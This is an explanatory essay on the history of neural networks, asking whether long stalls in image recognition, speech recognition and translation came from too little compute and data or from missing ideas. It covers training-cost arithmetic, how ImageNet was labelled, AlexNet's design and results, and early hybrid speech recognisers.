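# Were long stalls in AI vision, speech and language caused by missing compute and data, or by missing ideas?

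## What does it mean to say that a field was waiting for compute and data?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, one of the makers of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, looked back on the 1990s in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. Researchers then had "pretty good ideas", he said, but their machines allowed only very small demonstrations "that did not convince anyone". He concluded: "So the bottleneck was compute." (Today, he thinks, ideas are the scarcer thing.)

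His remark answers an old puzzle about artificial intelligence. For decades, programs that name the objects in a photograph, transcribe speech or translate between languages improved slowly. A stall is a period like this, when researchers publish a great deal but the central problem of their field stays far from solved. Then, within a few years in the 2010s, neural networks overtook the older methods in all three fields, though much of what went into those networks was not new. According to Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, most of the algorithmic parts had been in place for a few decades before researchers accepted the approach. On this view, the methods were waiting for fast processors and large collections of examples. Davour (2024), in *They used physics to find patterns in information*, the Nobel Foundation's account for lay readers, likewise credits vast amounts of data and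 an enormous increase in computing power.

The claim that a field was waiting for compute and data is plausible, but it can mean several different things. To tell them apart, readers need to know a little about how a neural network is trained and why training takes so much compute and data.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, called the non-linearity. A network with many layers is called "deep". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training means running the network on examples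 with known answers, measuring how wrong it is, and changing the weights slightly so that it is less wrong next time.

A network with one weight is enough to show the step. Its output is the weight times the input. If the weight starts at 0.5 and the input is 2, the output is 1. If the correct answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight as 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. Moving the weight against the slope by a small amount, say 0.05 times the slope's size, gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The output is then 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44.

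Real networks do the same for every weight at once, so they need a slope for every weight. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently. The algorithm starts at the last layer, works out the slopes there, and uses the chain rule of calculus to get each earlier layer's slopes from those of the layer after it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. The Nobel Committee for Physics says in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that they had reinvented it, and considers it more important that they showed networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one. The basic recipe was therefore public by the late 1980s.

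### Why the cost multiplies

Compute is the amount of calculation that training uses. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. The usual way of counting appears in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so two operations. Working backwards to find the slopes costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, and the total is

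training compute ≈ 6 × weights × examples × passes through the examples.

*Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems, gives a more general version that counts connections instead of weights. This matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image and so use each weight many times.

Suppose a network has 100,000 connections and trains on 10,000 examples, going through them 20 times. Training takes 6 × 100,000 × 10,000 × 20, or 120 billion FLOP. A computer that does a million operations a second finishes in about 33 hours. If the network and the set of examples were each a thousand times larger, training would take a million times as many operations, and the same computer would need about 3,800 years. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would finish in about 33 hours.

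Those invented factors are close to Hinton's for the real case. In lecture slides from 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he blames backpropagation's problems in 1986 on labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small and computers that were millions of times too slow. These numbers are rough. Three years earlier, in a course lecture called *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he had put the factors at hundreds for the data and thousands for the computers. Danny Hillis, who built the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer, in the 1980s, told Web of Stories that he was off by "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". In any case, nobody in the 1980s was close to what was needed. John Hopfield's well-known 1982 network, which does not use backpropagation, had 30 nodes and 435 connections. Davour reports that a version with 100 nodes, which would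 have had 4,950 connections, was too much for Hopfield's computer.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that the compute behind AI systems had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010.

### The ingredients

"Compute and data" covers several separate things, which arrived at different times and from different places.

- **Graphics processors (GPUs)**, chips that do many simple calculations at once, get credit for ending the stall in image recognition and for the first gains of deep networks in speech.
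- **Crowdsourced labels**, descriptions of pictures by many paid online workers, get the rest of the credit for image recognition.
- **Parallel text**, the same documents in two languages matched sentence by sentence, is supposed to have freed machine translation from hand-written rules.
- **Web text**, in quantities no library had ever put into machine-readable form, is the usual explanation for language models that write fluently.

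For speech recognition, the equivalent of parallel text was recordings with transcripts. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that speech recognition and translation had gone better than other language problems because this kind of data already existed, even though the tasks are harder than, for example, sorting documents by topic. People translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, in the European Union's offices or for television captions, and their work produces examples of the input paired with the desired output. Hardly anyone marks the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays for it.

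The processors also came from outside the field. Hooker explains that an ordinary processor is good at complicated sequences of instructions but has to fetch its data through one narrow channel, so it is poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications of a neural network. GPUs are well suited to them, and customers who wanted video games paid for their development. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) names web data and GPUs as the two outside developments that neural networks needed, and adds that "each of these needed the other."

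### Three claims that are easy to run together

In its weakest sense, "waiting" means the **necessity claim** that the winning method could not have succeeded without more compute or data than its inventors had. The stronger **sufficiency claim** is that the old method, unchanged, would have succeeded with that compute and data. The **priority claim** is about what researchers should have done. It holds that, during the stall, they would have gained more from seeking compute and data than from seeking new methods.

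Most statements on the subject support only the claim that compute and data were necessary, not that they were enough. Sutskever said that with much larger computers the researchers of the 1990s could "maybe" have shown that their ideas were viable, but he did not say that those ideas needed no further work. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) dates the rise of neural translation, first attempted in the 1990s, to the time when hardware could handle millions of parameters. That is only a claim about timing, and other things also changed in those two decades. Hooker argues from the principle that an undertaking with many requirements fails if any one of them is missing. If that is right, unsuitable hardware was enough to make neural networks fail, but suitable hardware alone was not enough to make them succeed.

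Hinton's slides fit the sufficiency claim less well, because only two of the four problems he lists for 1986, small datasets and slow computers, concern data and compute. The other two are the starting weights, which he says researchers set "in a stupid way", and the non-linearity, which was of the wrong type. Fixing those took new ideas, which were easy to try once somebody had thought of them. The slides do not rank the four problems, so a defender of sufficiency can still argue that the last two only slowed progress.

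A good idea can reduce the amount of data a method needs, which complicates the necessity claim. In the 2000s Hinton and his colleagues found a way to pre-train deep networks one layer at a time on unlabeled examples. The Nobel Committee treats this as a milestone but notes that other methods later replaced it. Both can be true because, as Hinton explains in his slides, pre-training helps a great deal when there are few labels compared with the number of weights, but training can work without it. So "not enough data" always means not enough for a particular method to reach a particular level of performance.

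An invented case shows how far apart the three claims can lie. In 1990 a small group builds a neural network that identifies birds by their song. It has a thousand recordings and one workstation, and it gets 40% of the species right. The field stalls. In 2010 another group reaches 95% with a million recordings, a set of GPUs and a new training rule. Afterwards somebody runs the two missing combinations:

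| | 1990 recordings and computer | 2010 recordings and GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| **1990 method** | 40% | 55% |
| **2010 method** | 50% | 95% |

The necessity claim is true here, since the winning method gets only 50% with the old ingredients. The sufficiency claim is false, since the old method gets only 55% with the new ones. The priority claim depends on facts outside the table. Suppose the recordings came from mobile phones and the GPUs from the games industry, both became available in 2008, and a few ornithologists could not have made either arrive sooner. Suppose also that the training rule needed only pencil and paper, and anyone could have found it in 1995. Then every year spent applying for larger computers was wasted, and a group that had worked on the rule would have ended the stall two years sooner. If volunteers would instead have gladly made a million recordings in 1992, the priority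 claim would be much more plausible, even though the table would be the same.

The table also shows why there may be no single answer to how much of the gain was due to compute and data. They account for 15 points if they are added before the method, and 45 if they are added after it. The method accounts for the remaining 40 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

### Four comparisons that can test them

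We seldom have all four cells filled in for a real field. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Still, we can fill in some cells after the fact and use partial substitutes for the others.

Running an old method unchanged with new compute and data directly tests whether they were enough, but it is hard to decide what counts as "unchanged". Understanding AI puts a well-known image network of 1998 at 60,000 weights and AlexNet at 60 million, and finds few design differences between AlexNet and its forerunners of the 1990s. Keeping the old network at its old size would make the test unfair, because nobody with the new computers would have left it so small. A fair test lets the network grow but keeps its design and training rule fixed. Even then, whoever runs it knows that success is possible and roughly where to look, which researchers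 during the stall did not know.

One way to test whether a field needed more compute and data is to try a modern method with only what was available during the stall. If the method does well, that weakens the claim that more were necessary. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimated how long it would have taken to train GPT-2, an early large language model, on BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world in late 2005. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, and BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives about 41 days. But large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of a machine's peak speed, according to Epoch AI, so it would probably have taken 80 to 140 days. One reader also doubted that enough text could have been found in 2005. BlueGene/L cost $290 million and stood in a nuclear weapons laboratory, so whether compute was "missing" in 2005 depends on whether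 one means the compute that existed in the world or the compute a language researcher could use.

Public contests often compare different methods on the same training data. If one method wins by a wide margin, the data alone cannot explain it. The ImageNet contest that AlexNet won was one such contest. However, these contests rarely fix the amount of compute, so the margin may come partly from the method and partly from the winner's processors.

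One test is to train the same system on a thousand examples, then ten thousand, then a hundred thousand, and measure the error each time. Suppose it goes from 40% to 36% to 32%, so that each tenfold increase removes four points. If that trend continues, getting to 8% takes six more tenfold increases, or a hundred billion examples. More data would then be "sufficient" only in a useless sense. A steeper drop in error would be evidence that the old method had only been short of examples.

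The priority claim is harder to assess, because it depends on what researchers could have known and obtained at the time. Pereira made something like this claim about his own time when he announced the 2009 article on Google's research blog and urged colleagues to stop pursuing elegant theories and make use of data. But a lack of compute is hard to separate from a lack of ideas. Dynomight argues that nobody trained a GPT-2 in 2005 because nobody knew what it would cost or how good it would be. Cheaper compute allowed more experiments, promising experiments drew in more people, and those people had further ideas. If so, some of the missing ideas depended on cheaper compute.

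It also matters whether researchers could have obtained the compute and data themselves. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. She also describes several attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to build special hardware for neural networks, which achieved little because there were too few buyers. A university laboratory could do little about that, but a persistent enough one could collect labelled images, and one began doing so in 2007.

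## What was image recognition missing before 2012?

Fei-Fei Li's laboratory began collecting labelled images in 2007, when she had just become a professor at Princeton. Her team was hardly thinking about neural networks, according to Understanding AI, yet the kind of network that would make the best use of the images had already existed for more than 25 years.

### A design that stayed with digits

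Kunihiko Fukushima published that design in 1980 and called it the neocognitron. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates the first deep convolutional network to 1979. The idea came from the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found two kinds of cells in the visual cortex of cats. "Simple" cells respond to an edge at a certain angle in one small spot, and "complex" cells respond to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. The neocognitron alternates layers modeled on these two kinds of cells.

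In a modern convolutional network, filters do the job of the simple cells. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The computer lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 25 pixels by the weight above it, adds up the results, moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. A high sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Pooling layers do the job of the complex cells. They keep only one number for each small block of sums, either the average or the largest, which shrinks the picture and makes small shifts in the image matter less. The next set of filters works on the shrunken picture, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and the set after that can respond to combinations of those combinations.

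Fukushima trained his network without backpropagation. In 1989, Yann LeCun at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his system. According to Understanding AI, it at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, but when LeCun and others tried larger and more complex images, "it didn't go well".

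The amount of computation explains part of this. A digit in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels. A 5 by 5 filter fits into it at 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so applying the filter takes 576 × 25 = 14,400 multiplications. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so the filter needs 75 weights and fits at 220 × 220 = 48,400 positions. Applying it takes 3.6 million multiplications, about 250 times as many, although the filter has only three times as many weights. Photographs also need many more filters than digits do, because they contain many more kinds of pattern.

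The other difficulty was a shortage of training examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images for ten digits, or about 6,000 of each. Caltech 101 had about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 per category. A large network trained on so few examples overfits, meaning it memorises the training pictures and fails on new ones.

Hand-designed features suited this scarcity much better, and they gave the best results on photographs until 2012. A widely used one, SIFT, describes a patch of an image by recording how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions. A program computes many of these descriptions per picture and condenses them into one long list of numbers. Then a support vector machine, a method that finds the widest gap between two groups of examples, learns to tell the categories apart. Because an engineer has already decided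 what to measure, the labels are needed only to train the support vector machine.

### Faces, and an argument for better examples

Researchers solved one problem much earlier, around 2000, when programs learned to find faces in photographs using little processing power. Mihai's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* describes a lecture in which Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, drew a lesson about data from this. Three different algorithms became prominent and worked about equally well, though textbooks now cover only the one by Viola and Jones (2001). According to Efros, the advance came from realising that a program also needs examples of pictures *without* faces.

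A face detector examines a photograph window by window. If it checks 100,000 windows and wrongly reports a face in one of every thousand, it produces 100 false alarms per photograph. Only training on windows without faces can reduce that number.

Three different algorithms got similar results, as one would expect if the examples decided the outcome. But I doubt this case shows that the field was waiting for data. Pictures without faces were never scarce, since any landscape would do. Researchers didn't know that such pictures were worth using, so they were missing an idea, though it was an idea about data. Efros's account also leaves out speed, for which the Viola and Jones detector became famous.

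Efros's other example separates the effect of data from the effect of the method more clearly. He had built a system that guessed where a photograph was taken by finding similar pictures in a very large collection. Researchers at Google then got better results with a neural network, but they had also enlarged the collection. Efros, who reviewed their paper, asked them to run the simple method on the larger collection. It did about as well as the network, so the gain on that task came from the data. The ImageNet contest provided a similar comparison for naming objects, with a very different result.

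### How ImageNet got its labels

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) aimed to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 concepts with an average of 500 to 1,000 clean, full-resolution images each.

Finding pictures on the web was easy, but people had to check them. Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to do this. She and her student Jia Deng worked out that it would take more than 18 years, even with a streamlined process. They also considered letting existing vision programs choose the pictures, but the collection would then have contained only what those programs could already recognise. They eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website opened a couple of years earlier where people all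 over the world do small tasks for small payments. With it the work took about two years.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the procedure:

1. For each concept, the team sent WordNet's synonyms to several image search engines. A search engine returns at most a thousand or so pictures per query, so they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
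2. Workers saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the concept, and marked those that contained it.
3. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample for each concept. From these votes the team calculated how likely a picture was to be correct, given the votes for and against it.
4. For the remaining pictures, they collected votes until that likelihood passed a threshold. A picture of a cat needed few votes, while a picture of a Burmese cat might need five.

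An independent check of 80 concepts found 99.7% of the pictures correct. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 concepts.

ImageNet's annual contest began in 2010 with 1,461,406 images in a thousand categories. That was 74 times as many images as its closest predecessor, the European contest PASCAL VOC, which had 19,737 images in 20 categories that year.

Image recognition needed people to label pictures and check the labels, not just more pictures. By 2008, the TinyImages collection already held 80 million pictures from the web, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and many of the labels were wrong because nobody had checked them. Human labor was the expensive part, and Mechanical Turk made it cheap. Before about 2005, a laboratory with Li's budget could not have bought that labor fast enough to be useful.

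### Old networks on new processors

GPUs became useful at about the same time. Until 2007, scientists who used one had to write their calculations as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this for neural networks, and Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists an example from 2004. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, released CUDA, a general programming language for them.

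In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) at Stanford used GPUs to train deep belief networks, which use Hinton's layer-by-layer pre-training. For large networks, they measured a speed-up of up to 70 times over a dual-core processor (55 in another version of the abstract). Training a network with 100 million weights now took about a day instead of several weeks. AlexNet, three years later, had 60 million weights. A convolutional network like AlexNet takes more computation to train per weight, but by 2009 the number of weights alone was no longer the obstacle.

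The closest thing to a test of the sufficiency claim in these years came from Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether all the refinements of the previous two decades were needed. They trained the simplest kind of network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation. They used no convolution or pre-training, and kept an old S-shaped non-linearity, the hyperbolic tangent. Before each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

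The best network built by Cireşan and colleagues had 12 million weights and got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35%. The best published results until then were 0.39% and 0.40%, from more complicated methods. Training took 114.5 hours on one graphics card. An ordinary processor ran backpropagation about 40 times slower and would have needed about six months. They estimated that processors in the 1990s were at least another 20 times slower, so the same run would have taken at least ten years then. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

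Their result shows that an old learning rule could win once it had enough compute, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Simard and colleagues had introduced the warping fairly recently, in 2003, and had reached 0.40% error with a convolutional network and no GPU. So a 40-fold speedup let a crude design beat a cleverer one by five fewer errors per ten thousand digits.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) then ran convolutional networks on GPUs in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, 10 to 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor. One pass through the training data of their largest network took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. They name the neocognitron as an ancestor and say the biggest design difference from LeCun's 1998 network was their pooling, which kept the largest value in each block instead of an average.

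They also tested CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, changing one thing at a time. Altering the training images reduced the error much more than adding compute did. Their basic network had an error of 28.9%. Shifting the training images at random by up to 5% cut this by 8.6 points, to 20.3%, and made each pass only about a fifth longer. Tripling the number of filters per layer then cut it by another 0.8 points, to 19.5%, but made each pass take nearly five times as long.

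But compute could improve accuracy in a different way. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained several networks and averaged their answers. On CIFAR-10, eight networks had an average error of 17.4% individually but 11.2% when combined, compared with 18.5% for the best earlier method. Thirty-five networks together reached 0.23% on MNIST, close to the human error of about 0.2%. On photographs of traffic signs, the combined networks had an error of 0.54%, half the human error rate. Training each network on a set of a million Chinese characters would have taken more than a year without GPUs, but took a few days with them.

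The same paper estimates that the computers of 2011 were more than 60,000 times faster than those of the early 1990s, and that a GPU added another factor of 50 to 100. The combined speedup is three to six million times, in line with the "millions" in Hinton's slides.

In 2011 these networks won four image recognition contests, but Hsu notes that the datasets were small and the wins did not change the field. Schmidhuber acknowledges in his own survey that traffic signs are a very restricted subject and that children are still much better at recognising things in general.

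### AlexNet

Nobody had yet trained a large convolutional network on ImageNet. Ilya Sutskever, then a student of Hinton's in Toronto, believed neural networks would improve with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to try training one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for CIFAR-10. He trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it.

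Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with eight layers of weights. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The first layer applies 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, moving them four pixels at a time. The second layer has 256 filters, the third and fourth have 384 each, and the fifth has 256. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Two of them have 4,096 units each, and the final one has an output for each of the thousand categories. These three layers hold most of the network's 60 million weights. Each of the five filter layers holds no more than 1% of the weights, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them increased the error.

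The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so it was split across two. Each card held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

The cards were Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards made for video games. Cireşan's group had already used two cards of the same model, and two of the previous model, for the January 2011 paper. ImageNet had been public since 2009. So for about the last year of the stall, at least one experienced group had the processors and could have obtained the labelled pictures, but the field lacked someone who thought combining them was worth a year's work.

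Large companies could muster far more compute than this. In the same year, Google researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled web images. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. What GPUs changed was the price, which allowed two students to do this kind of work at home. (Whether a supercomputer of an earlier decade could have trained AlexNet is a separate matter, taken up later.)

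### A contest with the data held fixed

All contestants in the ImageNet challenge received the same set of about 1.2 million training images. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses.

In the first two years Li's data seemed to make little difference. The winner in 2010 combined SIFT and other hand-designed features with a support vector machine and had an error of 28.2%. In 2011 the winner used similar ingredients and got 25.8%. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the bet on ImageNet had failed. Then came AlexNet:

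| Contest data | Best result with hand-designed features | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% in the contest, 25.7% in later publications | 17.0% |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% with the contest's images, 15.3% with extra images |

The famous comparison of AlexNet's 15.3% error with the runner-up's 26.2% is slightly unfair, because the Toronto team had also trained the 15.3% entry on other pictures from the full ImageNet collection. With only the images that every team had, their error was 16.4%, still almost ten points lower than the runner-up's. Russakovsky and colleagues show that chance in the selection of test images does not explain this gap. They redrew the test set at random thousands of times, and in 99.9% of cases AlexNet's error fell between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%.

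So with the same examples, the neural network made about two fifths fewer errors than the method using hand-designed features, even though that method had 74 times as many images as PASCAL VOC offered. Any benefit the larger dataset brought to image recognition therefore came through neural networks. Adding even more images helped AlexNet only a little. The full collection had more than ten times as many pictures as the contest, and adding it lowered AlexNet's error by only about one percentage point, although most of those pictures showed things outside the contest's thousand categories.

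The contest did not hold compute fixed, but there is little evidence that two GPUs running for a week would have helped the hand-designed features too. The University of Amsterdam's team was already using a GPU to train a support vector machine when it won the 2011 contest for locating objects in images, and its error rate for naming them that year was 31.0%. Methods of this kind could make little use of more compute because a person had fixed most of the steps in advance. A network can use it to add layers and filters, and learn what to put in them.

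Later results also suggest that data was not the whole explanation. Most entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. The classification images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, yet the winning error among systems trained only on those images fell from 16.4% to 11.7% and then to 6.7%. For the harder task of finding every object in a picture, Russakovsky and colleagues could separate the effect of more data from the effect of better methods. The Amsterdam team's 2013 system scored 22.6%, where higher is better. Training the same system on the larger 2014 set raised the score by 3.7 points to 26.3%, and a year's work on the method raised it another 5.7 points, to 32.0%, on the same larger set.

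The classification contest ended in 2017 with an error rate below 3%. In 2026, general-purpose AI models routinely name the objects in ordinary photographs.

### What was new in the network

AlexNet's victory doesn't by itself confirm that more compute and data were sufficient, because AlexNet was more than a larger version of LeCun's old network. Krizhevsky and colleagues list several changes, and they tested some of them with ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed.

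"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" ranks the non-linearity as the most important of its network's unusual features. LeCun's networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3, its slope is only about 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so after three such layers the signal that corrects the weights has shrunk to a millionth of its size. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so its slope for positive inputs is always 1. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with hyperbolic tangents.

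Dropout reduces overfitting by setting the output of each unit in two of the fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half at each training step. Each unit then has to learn something useful without relying on any particular other unit. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

The team used augmentation to create more training examples. Their program cut a random square of 224 by 224 pixels out of each 256 by 256 picture and sometimes mirrored it. That gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every image, though they are very similar. Without them, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colours, which lowered the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point.

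For the remaining changes they measured the top-5 error:

| Change | Reduction in top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Two GPUs instead of one, with twice as many filters in most layers | 1.2 points |
| Normalisation (scaling down a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same place) | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping blocks in the pooling layers | 0.3 points |

These add up to 2.7 points, while AlexNet's lead on the 2010 data was 8.7 points. If the effects simply add, which is not certain, the network would have won easily without any of these changes. The outcome depended on ReLU, dropout and the cropped and mirrored images, for which the paper gives no such figures.

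ReLU mainly saved time. With the old non-linearity, a training run of five to six days might have taken a month. That would have been tolerable for a single run, but Krizhevsky spent a year on trial and error, and he would have had time for about ten attempts instead of sixty. According to the paper, experiments with such large networks would not have been possible with the traditional units. ReLU therefore sped up training as much as several more graphics cards would have. Dropout, by contrast, used more compute to make the most of a limited number of labels.

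These ideas may not have been new. Schmidhuber dates rectified linear units (ReLU) to 1969 and a forerunner of dropout to the 1980s or 1990s. He is a party to the dispute over credit for deep learning, and admits that writing its history may look like a conflict of interest. Even if his dates are right, a formula in an old paper is of little use until someone shows that it helps in a deep network. Trying ReLU takes one line of code, yet researchers kept using the hyperbolic tangent for a long time. This suggests that they lacked knowledge as well as fast machines, though without the machines they had little chance to find out that ReLU helped.

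### Which claim the case supports

The claim that more data and compute were necessary holds up well for AlexNet. Even with 1.2 million labelled images, the network overfitted until its makers took strong measures to prevent it, so the 9,000 images in Caltech 101 would have been far too few. No university group could have done the training run on 1990s processors.

The sufficiency claim is well supported for digits and traffic signs, where Cireşan's networks won with the old non-linearity and without dropout. Nobody entered an enlarged 1998 network in the ImageNet contest, so the results can't settle the claim there. My guess is that such a network would have beaten the hand-designed features, because AlexNet beat them by so many points, but would have had a much higher error rate than AlexNet's 16.4%. Modern reruns of LeCun's 1989 network, discussed later, are more direct evidence.

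Li's experience is the best evidence for the priority claim. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she was right to carry on. Krizhevsky and colleagues also thought that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", although the error later fell by more than half on the same images. But Li's plan worked because she could use Mechanical Turk, and CUDA appeared the year her project began. Ten years earlier, a researcher with the same conviction would have faced the 18 years of labelling and then had no affordable way to train the network. Working on better features would probably have been more sensible for that researcher.

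## Why did neural networks for speech wait from the late 1980s until about 2010?

Speech researchers had labelled examples long before Li's workers began sorting pictures. In the 1990s an American and a European organisation started supplying laboratories with transcribed recordings, and by 1998 a group could train on 142 hours of American broadcast news. Some groups were already training neural networks on this speech, but most leading recognisers used an older design until about 2010. A lack of labels therefore can't be the main reason for the delay.

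### The part a network could replace

A recogniser of that period cut the sound into short frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and turned each frame into a few dozen numbers describing its mix of low and high frequencies. A hidden Markov model handled the order of the sounds. It represented each word as a chain of phones (basic speech sounds, such as the "k" in "cat") and each phone as a few states in a row. At every frame the model either stayed in its current state or moved to the next, so it handled a drawn-out vowel by staying in a state for more frames. Another component, usually a Gaussian mixture, scored how well each frame fitted each state. The mixture was a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to the training frames that belonged to the state. The program then searched for the words with the best combined score, which included a language model's estimate of how likely the word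 sequence was.

A neural network could take over the scoring and leave the rest of the recogniser alone. The network looks at a frame and its neighbours and outputs a probability for each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, give the conversion, which is Bayes' rule:

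p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

For any one frame, p(sound) is the same for all states, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output for each state by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives "s" a probability of 0.6 and "zh", the sound in the middle of "measure", 0.3. If "s" makes up 6% of the training frames and "zh" 1%, the scores are 10 and 30, so "zh" fits the sound better. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan described this hybrid design in a book in the early 1990s.

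### Early networks

The best-known early speech network, described in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1989), was trained for the much smaller job of deciding whether 15 frames of speech contained a "b", a "d" or a "g". Each of the eight units in its first layer took three neighbouring frames as input and applied the same weights at every position along the recording, much as a convolutional network applies a filter across a picture. The network could therefore recognise a sound that started slightly early or late. It got 98.5% of 1,946 test sounds right, against 93.7% for the team's best hidden Markov model, so it made about a quarter as many mistakes.

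This network had only about 500 weights. One run made 35,000 passes over 780 training examples of three speech sounds, which comes to about a trillion operations, and runs like this took several days on a four-processor supercomputer. Much of that time was avoidable, because Waibel's team changed the weights only after going through all the examples, and in small steps. Haffner, Waibel and colleagues (1988) changed them more often and took the largest steps that did not overshoot, as they describe in *音声ニューラルネットワークのためのバックプロパゲーションアルゴリズムの高速化*, a report on speeding up backpropagation for speech. Training on the same three sounds then took less than a minute on a computer of the same make, so the better procedure saved as much time as a computer thousands of times faster would have.

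Telling three consonants apart in a voice the network was trained on is much easier than transcribing a conversation. Sliding the weights along in time also solved a problem that hidden Markov models already handled well. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) think this overlap is probably why speech researchers abandoned convolutional networks. (Li Deng of Microsoft is not the Jia Deng who worked on ImageNet.) Sliding filters across *frequencies* helps much more, because it lets the network handle differences between speakers' vocal tracts, but researchers only demonstrated this in 2012, so what was missing here seems to have been an idea.

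Hybrids could transcribe whole sentences. The Edinburgh lecture slides *(Deep) Neural Networks* describe a typical one from the 1990s, nicknamed "The Big Dumb Neural Network". It took nine frames of speech as input and had one hidden layer of 4,000 units, 54 outputs and about 1.15 million weights. Such networks did about as well as Gaussian mixtures on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, but made more errors on news broadcasts and telephone calls.

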